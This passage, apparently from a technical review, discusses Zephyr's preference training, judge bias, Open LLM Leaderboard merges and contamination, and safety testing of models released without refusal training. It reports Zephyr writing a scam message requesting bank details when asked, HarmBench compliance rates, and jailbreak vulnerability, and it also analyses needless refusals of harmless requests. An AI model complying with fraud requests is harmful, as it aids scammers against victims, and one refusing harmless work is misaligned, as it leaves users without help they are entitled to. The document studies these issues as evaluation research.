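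| Share of preference pairs | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 12.9 |
| 40% | 12.1 | 14.6 |
| 100% | 14.7 | 17.3 |

DPO on all the pairs added 10.0 points before the correction and 8.6 after it, so most of the gain remains. Percentage points overstate the result a little, because both models' scores start near zero. DPO multiplied the model's odds of winning by 3.5 before the correction and by 2.2 after it.

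Length explains little of the early gains. As the share of pairs used for training rose to 20%, the length-corrected score rose by 4.2 points and the uncorrected score by 3.9. Between 20% and 40%, the uncorrected score rose by 3.5 points but the corrected one by only 1.7. Zheng, Wang and colleagues suspected that the model trained on 40% of the pairs had begun to use length as a shortcut. When they moved that model's weights slightly further in the direction of its DPO training, its answers became much longer without a lasting improvement in quality.

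These comparisons give only indirect evidence of how much longer Zephyr's answers became. The correction helps the SFT model more than the DPO model, which is what we would expect if DPO brought the answers closer in length to GPT-4 Turbo's.

### Reproductions by other groups

The runs on 5% to 40% of the pairs are also a partial reproduction, because an outside group did them by following Hugging Face's recipe on four A100s. The corrected score rose with every increase in data, which is hard to attribute to one lucky run.

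Two results from earlier sections suggest the same conclusion. Argilla's Notus, trained on different preference pairs, nearly matched Zephyr on MT-Bench. DPO also raised the MT-Bench score of *SimPO*'s Mistral 7B model by 0.61 points. This gain is between the 0.36 points that Tunstall and colleagues found after one epoch of DPO and the 0.70 they found after three.

The gain from DPO is therefore reproducible, but the exact scores are not, even between Hugging Face's own versions. The handbook's DPO model, trained with β = 0.01 instead of 0.1, scores 17.3% on the corrected AlpacaEval 2, compared with 13.2% for the published Zephyr. A team that follows "the Zephyr recipe" should compare its DPO model with its own SFT model, using the same judge, before comparing it with any published number.

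### Whether GPT-4 favored models it had taught

If GPT-4 favored models trained on its outputs, a judge from another company should score them lower. Li, Chiang and colleagues ran Arena-Hard with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as a second judge. Starling beta, whose training also relied on GPT-4's preferences, scored 23.0 with GPT-4 as judge and 45.0 with Claude. Claude generally gave higher scores, but it lowered one GPT-4 version's score from 37.9 to 30.6, below Starling beta's.

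That result is evidence against a bias specific to GPT-4, but both judges may be biased toward the same style. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score rose by about 7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 13 with Claude. Claude's results also agreed with human votes less often than GPT-4 Turbo's did (66.7% against 89.1%).

Neither experiment included Zephyr. The direct test would be to have judge models from several companies rescore Zephyr's and Llama's answers to the MT-Bench questions, ideally alongside human experts.

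### What the training cost in knowledge and math

Academic tests show whether the models lost any of the base model's abilities as their chat scores improved. The groups that published these figures used different testing rules, so small differences in this table mean little.

| Model | MMLU | Grade-school math | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 60.1 | 52.2, majority of eight attempts | Jiang and colleagues |
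| Zephyr | 61.1 | 11.4 | Zheng, Wang and colleagues |
| Zephyr | 58.6 | 28.0 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Zephyr with extrapolated weights | 61.0 | 27.3 | Zheng, Wang and colleagues |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 63.6 | 68.5 | *REBEL* |

Some of Zephyr's MMLU scores are above its base model's and some are below, so there is no sign that it lost much knowledge. It didn't gain the knowledge of a larger model either. Tunstall and colleagues list Llama 2 70B Chat at 69.8 on MMLU, eight points above Zephyr, and the Llama model also scores higher on ARC and HellaSwag. Zephyr scores higher only on TruthfulQA, whose questions appear in UltraFeedback.

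In math, Zephyr appears to have lost a great deal, but its score of 11.4 is misleading. The row with extrapolated weights comes from the method that Zheng, Wang and colleagues were developing, which continues in the direction that DPO moved the model:

θ_new = θ_DPO + α (θ_DPO − θ_SFT)

The Zephyr experiment used α = 0.1, so a weight that DPO had changed from 0.50 to 0.52 would move to 0.522. This small step raised the math score from 11.4 to 27.3 but the MT-Bench score by only 0.04. If DPO had destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic, a further step in the same direction should have lowered the math score further. More likely, Zephyr often wrote its answers in a form that the scoring program missed, and the step changed that form. Zephyr's score of 28.0 under Ivison and colleagues' rules supports this explanation.

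Even 28 is low for a model built on Mistral 7B; OpenChat, which has the same base, scored 68.5. Zephyr's low score may be due to UltraChat's lack of math problems, in which case the model lost its math skills before DPO or the training never drew them out. Measuring how much preference training itself lowered the score would require testing the base model, the SFT model and Zephyr with the same worked examples and a scorer that accepts the right number anywhere in the answer.

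### Which gains held, and how the models compare now

The improvement from DPO has the strongest support. It appeared in models from several groups and in scores from several judges, and most of it remained after correcting for response length. Human votes also support the claim that a distilled seven-billion-parameter model could match Llama 2 70B Chat, although that evidence comes from OpenChat and Starling.

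Zephyr's lead over Llama shrank on a retest, and human judges preferred Llama. MT-Bench had too few questions to establish Zephyr's lead.

It remains unclear how much GPT-4's bias toward its own style contributed to Zephyr's MT-Bench score, or how much DPO reduced math ability. The votes are also inconclusive on whether people prefer Starling to OpenChat, since Starling was six points ahead in December 2023 and six points behind on hard prompts in 2025.

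Zephyr, OpenChat and Starling are now far behind newer models of similar or smaller size. On hard prompts in October 2025, LMArena rated Google's Gemma 3 4B at 1281, which means it would beat Zephyr about 73% of the time and OpenChat about 65%. Llama 3.2 3B was level with Starling. SmolLM2, with only 1.7 billion parameters, scored 1149 to Zephyr's 1112, although it ranked slightly lower than Zephyr across all prompts.

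The small models of 2026 have probably widened the gap. On competition math, the base version of Mistral AI's three-billion-parameter Ministral scores about twice as high as the base version of Gemma 3 4B.

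## Model merging and contamination on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Many people who built on Mistral 7B after Zephyr aimed for a high place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. By January 2024, most of the leaderboard's top 7B models were *merges*, which combine the weights of several trained models into one without further training. Some scored well partly because a model they were derived from had been trained on the test questions.

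### How the leaderboard worked

Hugging Face's RLHF team built the leaderboard in 2023 because it couldn't reproduce the scores in other groups' papers. The team ran every model on the same questions with the same software. Anyone could submit a model, and the team tested submissions in order of arrival, using spare time on a research cluster. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the leaderboard had about 7,500 models in its first year and more than two million visitors in ten months.

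By the end of 2023, the leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six tests, having added Winogrande (working out which noun a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K to the original four. All the questions and answers were public.

Small differences in this average meant little. The model card for *Marcoro14-7B-slerp*, by Maxime Labonne (username mlabonne), who made many of the best-known merges, lists standard errors of 1.4 points on ARC, 0.4 on HellaSwag, 1.5 on TruthfulQA and 1.2 on Winogrande. If the errors on MMLU and GSM8K are about 0.4 and 1.3 points, as the sizes of those tests imply, the six-test average has a standard error of about 0.45 points.

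The scoring was also faulty on GSM8K. The software treated a colon as the end of an answer, which penalized wordy models and may have contributed to Zephyr's low score.

### Why fine-tuned versions of one model can be merged

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a network that works much worse than either. A feature that one network stores in its tenth neuron may be in the other's fiftieth, so the average mixes unrelated features.

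Fine-tuned versions of one base model don't have this problem because they share most of their training history. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that networks with a shared history can often be averaged without losing accuracy. SFT also changes each weight very little, usually by less than 0.002, according to *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

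Most merging methods work with these changes, called *task vectors*. If θ₀ is the base model and θᵢ a fine-tuned version, the task vector is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. *Task arithmetic* adds the task vectors to the base:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1/n, this is a plain average of the models' weights. The table shows how two models' changes (in thousandths) to three weights combine.

| Weight | Model A | Model B | Average | Sum (λ = 1) | TIES |
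|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models raise it | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Only A changes it much | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.05 | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| The models disagree | +2.0 | −1.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +2.0 |

If the first weight was 0.5000 in the base model, it becomes 0.5015 in the averaged model. In the other two rows, averaging removes at least half of A's change, even if A's performance depends on it and B's doesn't.

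**TIES** tries to prevent this loss. It resets each model's smallest changes to zero, typically keeping the largest 20%. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. In the last row, it discards B's change, which could hurt B's skill.

**DARE** deletes a random share p of each model's weight changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a change of 0.002 has a 90% chance of becoming zero and a 10% chance of becoming 0.020, so its expected value stays the same. Each layer adds up thousands of such terms, so the errors largely cancel. Two models then both change the same weight only about 1% of the time, so they rarely conflict. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes with little effect, but the method failed on models with extensive further pretraining, whose weights had changed by around 0.03.

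**SLERP**, or spherical linear interpolation, combines exactly two models by moving along an arc between their weight vectors:

θ(t) = [ sin((1 − t)Ω) θ_A + sin(tΩ) θ_B ] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between the vectors, and t runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). Interpolating along the arc preserves length, while a plain average can shorten the result. The average of two vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.71 if they are at right angles, but 0.999 if they are five degrees apart. Two light fine-tunes of the same base model should point in nearly the same direction, so SLERP probably differs little from a weighted average for them.

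### The ancestors of NeuralBeagle14-7B

In January 2024, mlabonne (2024) announced *NeuralBeagle14-7B*, the top-ranked model of about seven billion parameters. Its ancestry, pieced together from model cards and forum posts, includes several merges.

| Model | How it was made |
|---|---|
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | DPO on Beagle14-7B, using Argilla's version of a preference dataset from Intel |
| Beagle14-7B | Merge of UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 and Argilla's version of Marcoro14 |
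| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | SLERP merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | DPO on MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, itself a merge |
| Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | DARE and TIES merge of 14 models, then SLERP with trinity-v1 |
| trinity-v1 | Merge that includes a model fine-tuned on Nectar |

The 14 models include Starling alpha, which was also trained on Nectar, and MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, which therefore appears in the tree twice. Nectar contains prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the six tests. So at least two of NeuralBeagle's ancestors were trained on a dataset that includes test questions, although NeuralBeagle's own final training data may have had none.

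EmbeddedLLM, which made the 14-model merge, had noticed the problem. In a December 19 update to *Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1* (2023), it said it had built a replacement without Starling, MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling and trinity-v1. Four weeks later, a descendant of the original merge led the ranking.

Labonne's cards show where the gain over Marcoro14 came from.

| Test | Marcoro14 | NeuralBeagle14 | Change |
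|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 69.80 | 72.95 | +3.15 |
| HellaSwag | 87.13 | 88.34 | +1.21 |
| MMLU | 65.11 | 64.55 | −0.56 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.54 | 69.93 | +6.39 |
| Winogrande | 81.61 | 82.40 | +0.79 |
| GSM8K | 70.89 | 70.28 | −0.61 |
| Average | 73.01 | 74.74 | +1.73 |

TruthfulQA accounts for about 60% of the improvement, while knowledge and math scores did not improve. The last round of DPO, which turned the merged model Beagle14 into NeuralBeagle, did not change the leaderboard average.

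### When a merge really combines skills

Yu and colleagues merged a chat model, a math model and a code model, all with 13 billion parameters. The three-way merge beat the chat model by 3.10% on AlpacaEval. The chat-math merge beat the math model by 3.18% on GSM8K, and the chat-code merge beat the code model by 19.57% on a programming test. A merge should be compared with whichever parent scores higher on each test. On the programming test that may have been the chat model, which can also write code, so the 19.57% gain is less impressive than it looks.

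A merged model usually performs worse on each task than the model fine-tuned for that task. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, an older Google language model, separately for several tasks. The fine-tuned models averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. Averaging their weights gave a single model that scored 59.6, while merging them with TIES gave one that scored 76.9. One model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1, so joint training is better when the data is available.

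The leaderboard merges were different, since their parents were mostly general chat models with overlapping training. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merges of this kind in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. For each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, they collected 12 public fine-tunes and merged random subsets of two to 12. Across 16 benchmarks, only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than both the base and the individual fine-tunes, and the gain was generally under 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model's score, partly because its settings kept only the largest 10% of the changes and then multiplied the merged result by 0.1.

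These results make it unlikely that combined skills alone explain large jumps on the leaderboard, but they don't rule out a small real gain for NeuralBeagle. On a separate set of tests, it beat a January 2024 version of OpenChat 3.5 by 17.8 points on TruthfulQA, 3.5 on BIG-Bench, 3.1 on a suite that includes ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and 1.9 on AGIEval. The AGIEval figure is probably closest to the true improvement in general ability, because that test wasn't part of the leaderboard.

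### Picking the best of many attempts

A merge takes minutes and needs no training, so one person can make dozens and keep the one that scores best. Even if all of them are equally good, the winner's score will be too high.

If N equally good models take the same tests, and each model's average score contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the best score will exceed the true level by σ · c_N on average, where c_N is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Models that answer the same questions have some of their error in common, so the table uses σ = 0.3 points instead of the full 0.45.

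| Number of models | c_N | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

An excess of nearly a point is enough to move a model up many places, but it is too small to explain NeuralBeagle's 1.73-point lead over Marcoro14. Real merges also share parents, so a hundred of them provide fewer than a hundred independent chances.

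As with MT-Bench, rerunning the winner on the same questions would not expose the error. When people merge the winners, they pass on weights that fit the public questions, and many rounds of this amount to slow training on the test. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues count this kind of selection as contamination, alongside direct leaks and leaks through synthetic data.

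Labonne's AutoMerger was close to an experiment on selection. It picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them with fixed settings, according to kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*. Among 110 of its merges, those with higher TruthfulQA scores tended to score lower on the other tests.

YamshadowExperiment28-7B, a model created by AutoMerger, ranked first among 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard*, Labonne reported that it ranked ninth among AutoMerger's own models on a different set of tests, though the scores were close. It also failed several math and reasoning problems and sometimes printed stray turn markers. It wasn't a bad model, since it did very well on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. But Labonne suspected that it overfitted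 the leaderboard, which he called "anything but surprising when you randomly merge 156 models".

### Test questions in the training data

Nathan Lambert, posting as natolambert, reported one source of contamination early. In the thread *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Lambert warned that Zephyr and a model in development at the Allen Institute had been trained on prompts from the test. Hugging Face asked for a list of affected models and later closed the thread for inactivity.

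The leak matters more than shared questions alone would, because GPT-4 had scored the answers partly for truthfulness. DPO on those pairs therefore trains much the same preference for true answers over false ones that TruthfulQA tests.

In December 2023, users traced many of the top models to UltraFeedback or Nectar in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Hugging Face ran its own test, found contamination on at least TruthfulQA, and flagged the models, including trinity-v1 and several related models. The first list wrongly included SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had used a version of UltraFeedback with the TruthfulQA prompts removed.

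GSM8K is a less clear case. MetaMathQA, a popular math dataset that later went into SmolTalk, consists of rewritten problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Its developers said they had never used test questions, and they published their code and data. Training on a benchmark's training set is allowed, but it gives a model practice at that kind of problem, so a high GSM8K score is weaker evidence of general math ability.

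Some contamination was deliberate. According to its model card, *UDKai_Garrulus* was trained for a few minutes with DPO on slightly modified Winogrande questions and became the first seven-billion-parameter model to average above 75%. Hromada (2024), in *Turdus*, published scores on the leaderboard's other five tests for a milder version, trained with one pass through the data instead of two.

| Test | Before | After training on Winogrande |
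|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 |

Contamination with one test can therefore raise scores on others. Hromada saw this as a sign that the questions teach common sense. Another possibility is that DPO on right and wrong completions trains a model to choose between given options. Three of the multiple-choice scores rose, while the score on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, fell by three points.

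These models were soon merged into others. In January 2024, MichaelKarpe reported that every seven-billion-parameter model ranked above NeuralBeagle appeared to be contaminated, mostly through merges with Garrulus or Turdus. Hugging Face flagged the reported models. Users then traced NeuralBeagle's own ancestry in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a thread started by rishiraj. Labonne agreed that NeuralBeagle should also be flagged, expressed embarrassment at having spread contaminated models, and began rebuilding the merges from cleaner parent models.

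A contamination flag means only that a model's score can't be trusted, and the model can still be useful. Several users said that one of the flagged merges was the best small model they had tried for dialogue and role play.

### Why detection tests didn't settle the matter

Yeyito published a test in *Tool* that compared a suspect model with a reference model on a benchmark's questions. Under the code's rule of thumb, a result above 0.85 meant the suspect model had very likely trained on those questions.

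On GSM8K, MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling scored 0.99, but its base model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.91. Most models derived from Mistral 7B scored around 0.95, so the threshold couldn't distinguish inherited contamination from contamination added by fine-tuning. Zephyr scored 0.7 to 0.8, lower than its base, although fine-tuning on chat data can't undo earlier exposure to a test. The result also depended on which reference model was used. The Winogrande version gave nearly every model a score close to zero, which Yeyito attributed to a bug. Yeyito stopped testing new models because of the computing cost.

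Later methods haven't solved the problem of detecting contamination. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, found that none of the techniques tested could reliably tell contaminated math problems from clean ones. The contaminated problems had leaked into pretraining data by accident, and Mathis suspects that contamination from fine-tuning is easier to detect. Where developers have published their training data, searching it is more reliable.

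### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face asked people to label merges and hid both merges and flagged models from the default view. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that this grouped honest merges with flagged and deleted models. Hugging Face said it kept flagging manual because people could use an automatic system against competitors.

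Hugging Face flagged models manually and usually didn't flag those that their owners had already deleted. Marcoroni-7B-v3 disappeared from the site without a flag, while models derived from it stayed on the leaderboard. The site also had no good way to make people declare which models theirs were built from or what data they were trained on.

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six tests. It said that models had reached human-level scores on some of them and that GSM8K and TruthfulQA had leaked into fine-tuning data. The new tests were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR (long puzzles such as murder mysteries) and the hardest problems from MATH.

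The average changed too. Each score now counted only the part above random guessing:

normalized score = 100 × (score − random) / (100 − random)

Suppose model A scores 0 on a math test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. After normalization, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, so B has the higher average, 5 to 2.

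*Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places. Five of the old top ten stayed fairly stable, including the chat versions of Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B. Some models with high GSM8K scores fell almost to zero on the hard MATH problems, which suggests that they had learned only one kind of question. The first new top ten contained no seven-billion-parameter merges by hobbyists, which proves little because Hugging Face had begun with a hand-picked list of models. It also let users vote on which submissions to test next.

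Disputes continued after the leaderboard adopted new questions. Users of the new version, including fblgit in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, complained that some makers presented merges as trained models. In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct math answers over their formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard later that year, after testing about 11,000 models, and now lists it among its archived projects.

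### Merging since the leaderboard

Large developers use merging for purposes unrelated to rankings. According to GLADIA's 2025 overview, *Model Merging*, ByteDance found merging effective in pretraining, and Cohere reported similar benefits for its Command A model. Hugging Face used a merge to restore SmolLM3's long-context ability. Hitit and colleagues list other uses, such as building a distillation teacher from models with different objectives and limiting what a model forgets during fine-tuning.

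In these cases, the developer knows what each parent learned and is trying to combine or recover a specific ability. People who merged models for the leaderboard often had neither this knowledge nor such a goal. The 14-model merge and Marcoro14 used identical SLERP settings for each group of layers, which suggests that people were copying a template.

### Checks before believing a leaderboard gain

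A contamination check on a merged model starts by listing every parent back to the base model, along with its training data, and searching that data for the test questions. An ancestor with missing data should count as a possible source, because a merge can inherit the effect of contamination even if its own training set contains no test questions.

The next step is to check which test scores changed. If one test accounts for most of the gain, recalculating the average without it shows how much remains. Leaving out TruthfulQA, for example, cuts NeuralBeagle's lead over Marcoro14 from 1.73 points to 0.80. No gain on the remaining tests would suggest contamination or narrow training, but Turdus shows that a gain on several tests doesn't rule out either.

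The number of attempts also matters, including discarded ones. Under the assumptions above, about 0.75 points of the winner's score may be luck if it was chosen from 100 merges. A developer can avoid the need to correct for this by choosing the winner on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

The best evidence is a test that was not used for selection, preferably with questions written after the parent models finished training. It should compare the merge with its strongest parent, using the same software for both and the right chat template for each. Someone should also read a sample of the answers marked wrong, because a colon or an unexpected number format has been enough to change a model's rank.

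## Checking safety in models released without refusal training

The leaderboard and the chat benchmarks reward correct or helpful answers, so a model can do well on all of them and still write a scam message for anyone who asks. *Refusal training* teaches a model to decline such requests, and Zephyr's developers left it out.

### What the developers said

Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they were mainly concerned with helpfulness and had not considered whether Zephyr produces harmful text or gives illegal advice. They explained that safety data is harder to put together because distillation depends on the output of publicly available models. On the model card, Hugging Face reported that removing the datasets' built-in alignment had raised Zephyr's MT-Bench score, but gave no figure. It warned that the model was likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. Unlike ChatGPT, Zephyr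 had no filter checking its replies.

The Zephyr paper's appendix gives two examples. Asked for a scam text message, both the SFT and the DPO version wrote one that requested the victim's bank details. The DPO version added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes, which a scammer could delete. Asked to "roast" the user, a harmless request, the SFT version mocked the user's taste in music and cooking, while the DPO version offered constructive criticism instead of the rudeness the user wanted. Two examples can't show how often the models respond in these ways. Tunstall and colleagues thought that adding red-teaming examples (prompts written to provoke harmful answers) to the DPO stage would probably help.

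According to The Decoder, Starling's developers wrote that training on AI feedback had mainly improved the model's helpfulness and safety. Their evidence was its scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, neither of which tests safety. They also acknowledged that Starling was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, because they hadn't trained it to resist them.

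### How filtering the data removes refusals

A student trained with SFT has no separate rule about harmful requests. If its teacher answers some of them with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", training makes those words more likely after similar requests. If a filter deletes these dialogues, the remaining data contains no refusals and teaches the student only to do what the user asks.

Zephyr's team wanted to remove stock phrases that spoiled answers to ordinary questions. But ChatGPT used much the same wording for needless disclaimers and justified refusals, so a filter based on that wording is likely to remove both.

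The preference stage could then push the student further toward compliance. UltraFeedback scores answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. Suppose one answer to a harmful request complies and gets a 4 on all four aspects, while another refuses and gets a 5 for truthfulness and honesty but a 1 for helpfulness and instruction-following. The refusal averages 3 and becomes a candidate for the rejected answer. GPT-4 may often have scored refusals higher than this, but none of the four aspects required it to.

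Gudibande and colleagues tested imitation models trained without such a filter. They gave the models the openings of texts that tend to turn toxic and scored the continuations for toxicity automatically. The models became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT output, because they learned to abstain as ChatGPT did. The researchers concluded that imitation can save a developer the cost of writing safety data. But their test measures offensive language, not willingness to help with fraud or violence.

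### How HarmBench measures compliance

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested that willingness directly with 510 harmful requests based on the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies. Of these, 200 are *standard* requests that need no extra material, 100 are *contextual* requests that refer to an accompanying passage, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 110 involve images. The team tried to leave out requests that many people make for good reasons, such as requests for encryption code, which is useful to criminals but also to anyone who writes security software.

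Each model generates up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. A classifier then judges whether the model complied with the request or clearly tried to. Broken code counts as compliance if it is a real attempt, so the result measures willingness rather than skill, and small models can be compared with large ones.

The classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B Chat that Mazeika and colleagues trained to reproduce GPT-4's judgments. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. Many earlier tests searched answers for set phrases, and Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum answer length could shift their results by up to 30%.

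The table shows how often each model complied when the user simply asked, with no attempt to disguise the request.

| Model | Safety training | Standard requests | Contextual requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Several rounds of red teaming | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Several rounds of red teaming | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | Only what it copied from ChatGPT | 21.5% | 52.0% |
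| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | None specific | 46.0% | 86.0% |
| OpenChat 3.5, December 2023 | None specific | 50.5% | 74.0% |
| Starling alpha | Reward model partly for harmlessness | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| Zephyr | None | 83.0% | 86.0% |

Zephyr complied with five of every six standard requests. With 200 requests, that rate has a standard error of less than three percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap between Zephyr and the other models. The base model can't fully explain it either, because Mistral AI's own chat model also had no specific safety training and complied with only 46%. Zephyr's training data probably explains much of the difference.

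Starling's result counts against its developers' claim. It complied more often than OpenChat on both kinds of request, and the gap of 14.5 points on standard requests is about three standard errors. Starling started from an earlier version of OpenChat 3.5 than the one in the table, so this isn't an exact before-and-after comparison, but a model that had become safer should not be 14 points worse than a closely related one.

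Vicuna's behavior supports the idea that student models inherit refusals from their teachers. Its developers trained it on shared ChatGPT conversations and added no safety training, yet it refused most standard requests. Its compliance rates are close to those of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which were 16.5% for standard requests and 43.0% for contextual ones. Its refusals are also worded similarly. In answers published by the Stanford AIMS Lab, Vicuna refused a request for a guide to help a minor buy a handgun illegally with the words "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide". The same records mark Zephyr's answer as a failure.

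However, a student model doesn't reliably inherit its teacher's caution. Koala 7B, also trained partly on ShareGPT, complied with 49.5% of standard requests, even though its developers had included adversarial prompts to make it safer. A student also can't inherit more caution than its teacher has, and both Vicuna and GPT-3.5 did much worse on contextual requests, which are more specific and so potentially more useful to someone planning harm.

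A small model can refuse as consistently as a large one. The three sizes of Llama 2 Chat complied with at most 0.5% of standard requests, and Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within model families. Zephyr's compliance therefore results from a training choice rather than its size of seven billion parameters.

### Truthfulness and needless refusals

An assistant can also do harm by answering an innocent question wrongly. On TruthfulQA, Tunstall and colleagues list Zephyr at 57.4 and Llama 2 70B Chat at 44.9, although Zephyr's preference data contained questions from that test. The leak may not have raised the score much, since Mistral AI's first chat model scored 56.3 without Zephyr's preference training. The test covers common misconceptions and doesn't measure how often a model invents details in a long answer. It also has little to do with refusals, as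 Zephyr scored higher than Llama 2 70B Chat but complied with 83% of standard harmful requests.

The opposite fault is refusing harmless requests. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), which examines Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset of human preferences, cites earlier research in which training on such preferences made models refuse harmless prompts. It also cites work in which similar training increased gender bias or led models to express stronger political opinions.

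HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Llama 2's zeros therefore don't measure how often it refuses ordinary questions. OR-Bench tests for such refusals with 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are harmless, including about 1,000 that are hard even for strong models. It also has 600 truly toxic prompts to detect models that accept everything.

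Needless refusals matter because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests a day and five are harmful. Training that cuts its compliance with harmful requests from 83% to 1% prevents about four harmful answers a day. If the same training makes it refuse 5% of harmless requests, about 50 of those go unanswered each day. That tradeoff may be worthwhile when the harmful requests are serious enough, but a developer can only decide this after measuring both rates.

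### Adding refusals to SFT and DPO

In *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, Hugging Face later tried to add safety to Mistral 7B Instruct, which the company found very helpful but short on guardrails. One of the model's answers made the team worry about personalized scams. They used *constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic in which a model criticizes its own answer according to written principles and then rewrites it. The rewritten answer can serve as an SFT example, or as the chosen answer in a preference pair with the original as the rejected one.

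Both training stages combined the safety data with Zephyr's usual data. A user's rerun of the first stage, *mistral-7b-sft-constitutional-ai* on Hugging Face, uses the harmlessness dialogues and the 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. For the second stage, Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI* lists DPO on both UltraFeedback and the harmlessness pairs.

The log of that DPO run is hard to interpret. On held-out pairs, the average margin was larger than Zephyr's (4.67 against 3.80), but the accuracy was lower (67% against 78%). The model must have separated some pairs by a very wide margin while ordering many others wrongly. If the wide margins came from the harmlessness pairs, the model might have learned caution or merely a recognizable style of refusal, and the averages don't show which.

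It is also unclear whether, or how much, safety training made the models less helpful. In March 2024, GitHub user JingtongSu reported in an issue that the constitutional AI models didn't reach their published MT-Bench scores. MT-Bench results vary between set-ups, as Zephyr's own retest showed, so this report doesn't prove that safety training made the models worse. A fair estimate of the effect would require comparing them with a model trained on the same data without the harmlessness examples.

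### Why safety pairs from several models can fail

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that safety pairs combining a strong model's careful answer with the student's own careless one produced some of the least safe models they trained, though a team might expect such pairs to work best.

The researchers used six base models with seven or eight billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each went through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then DPO with 10,000 safety prompts. Only the source of the answers changed. GPT-4o then scored each model's responses to 100 harmful prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as a failure.

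The safest models were trained on pairs of answers that the student generated and a reward model ranked. Training on answers pooled from six or 11 models produced less safe models. The results were worse still when the student's answer was paired with one from GPT-4o, one from a larger model, or the human-chosen answer from the original dataset.

A likely reason is that the student learned to recognize GPT-4o's style, which was apparently enough to order the pairs correctly. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, the training logs show the DPO loss falling almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple classifier could also easily tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Further training then had little effect, because pairs with wide margins barely change the model. When the student writes both answers, they share a style, so training has to rely more on their content.

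With only 100 test prompts, small differences between models mean little, and the result depends on whether the reward model can recognize a safe answer. Still, the explanation fits D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' finding that pairing a student model's answers with fresh ones from GPT-4 Turbo made the student worse.

This result seems to conflict with the finding by Cai and colleagues that students learned code and math better when the rejected answers came from a smaller model. But a student should partly be learning to avoid the superficial features of weak code, such as clumsy structure, while the style of a refusal has much less to do with whether the request was harmful. Students may therefore benefit from a mixture of sources for coding but need their own answers for safety.

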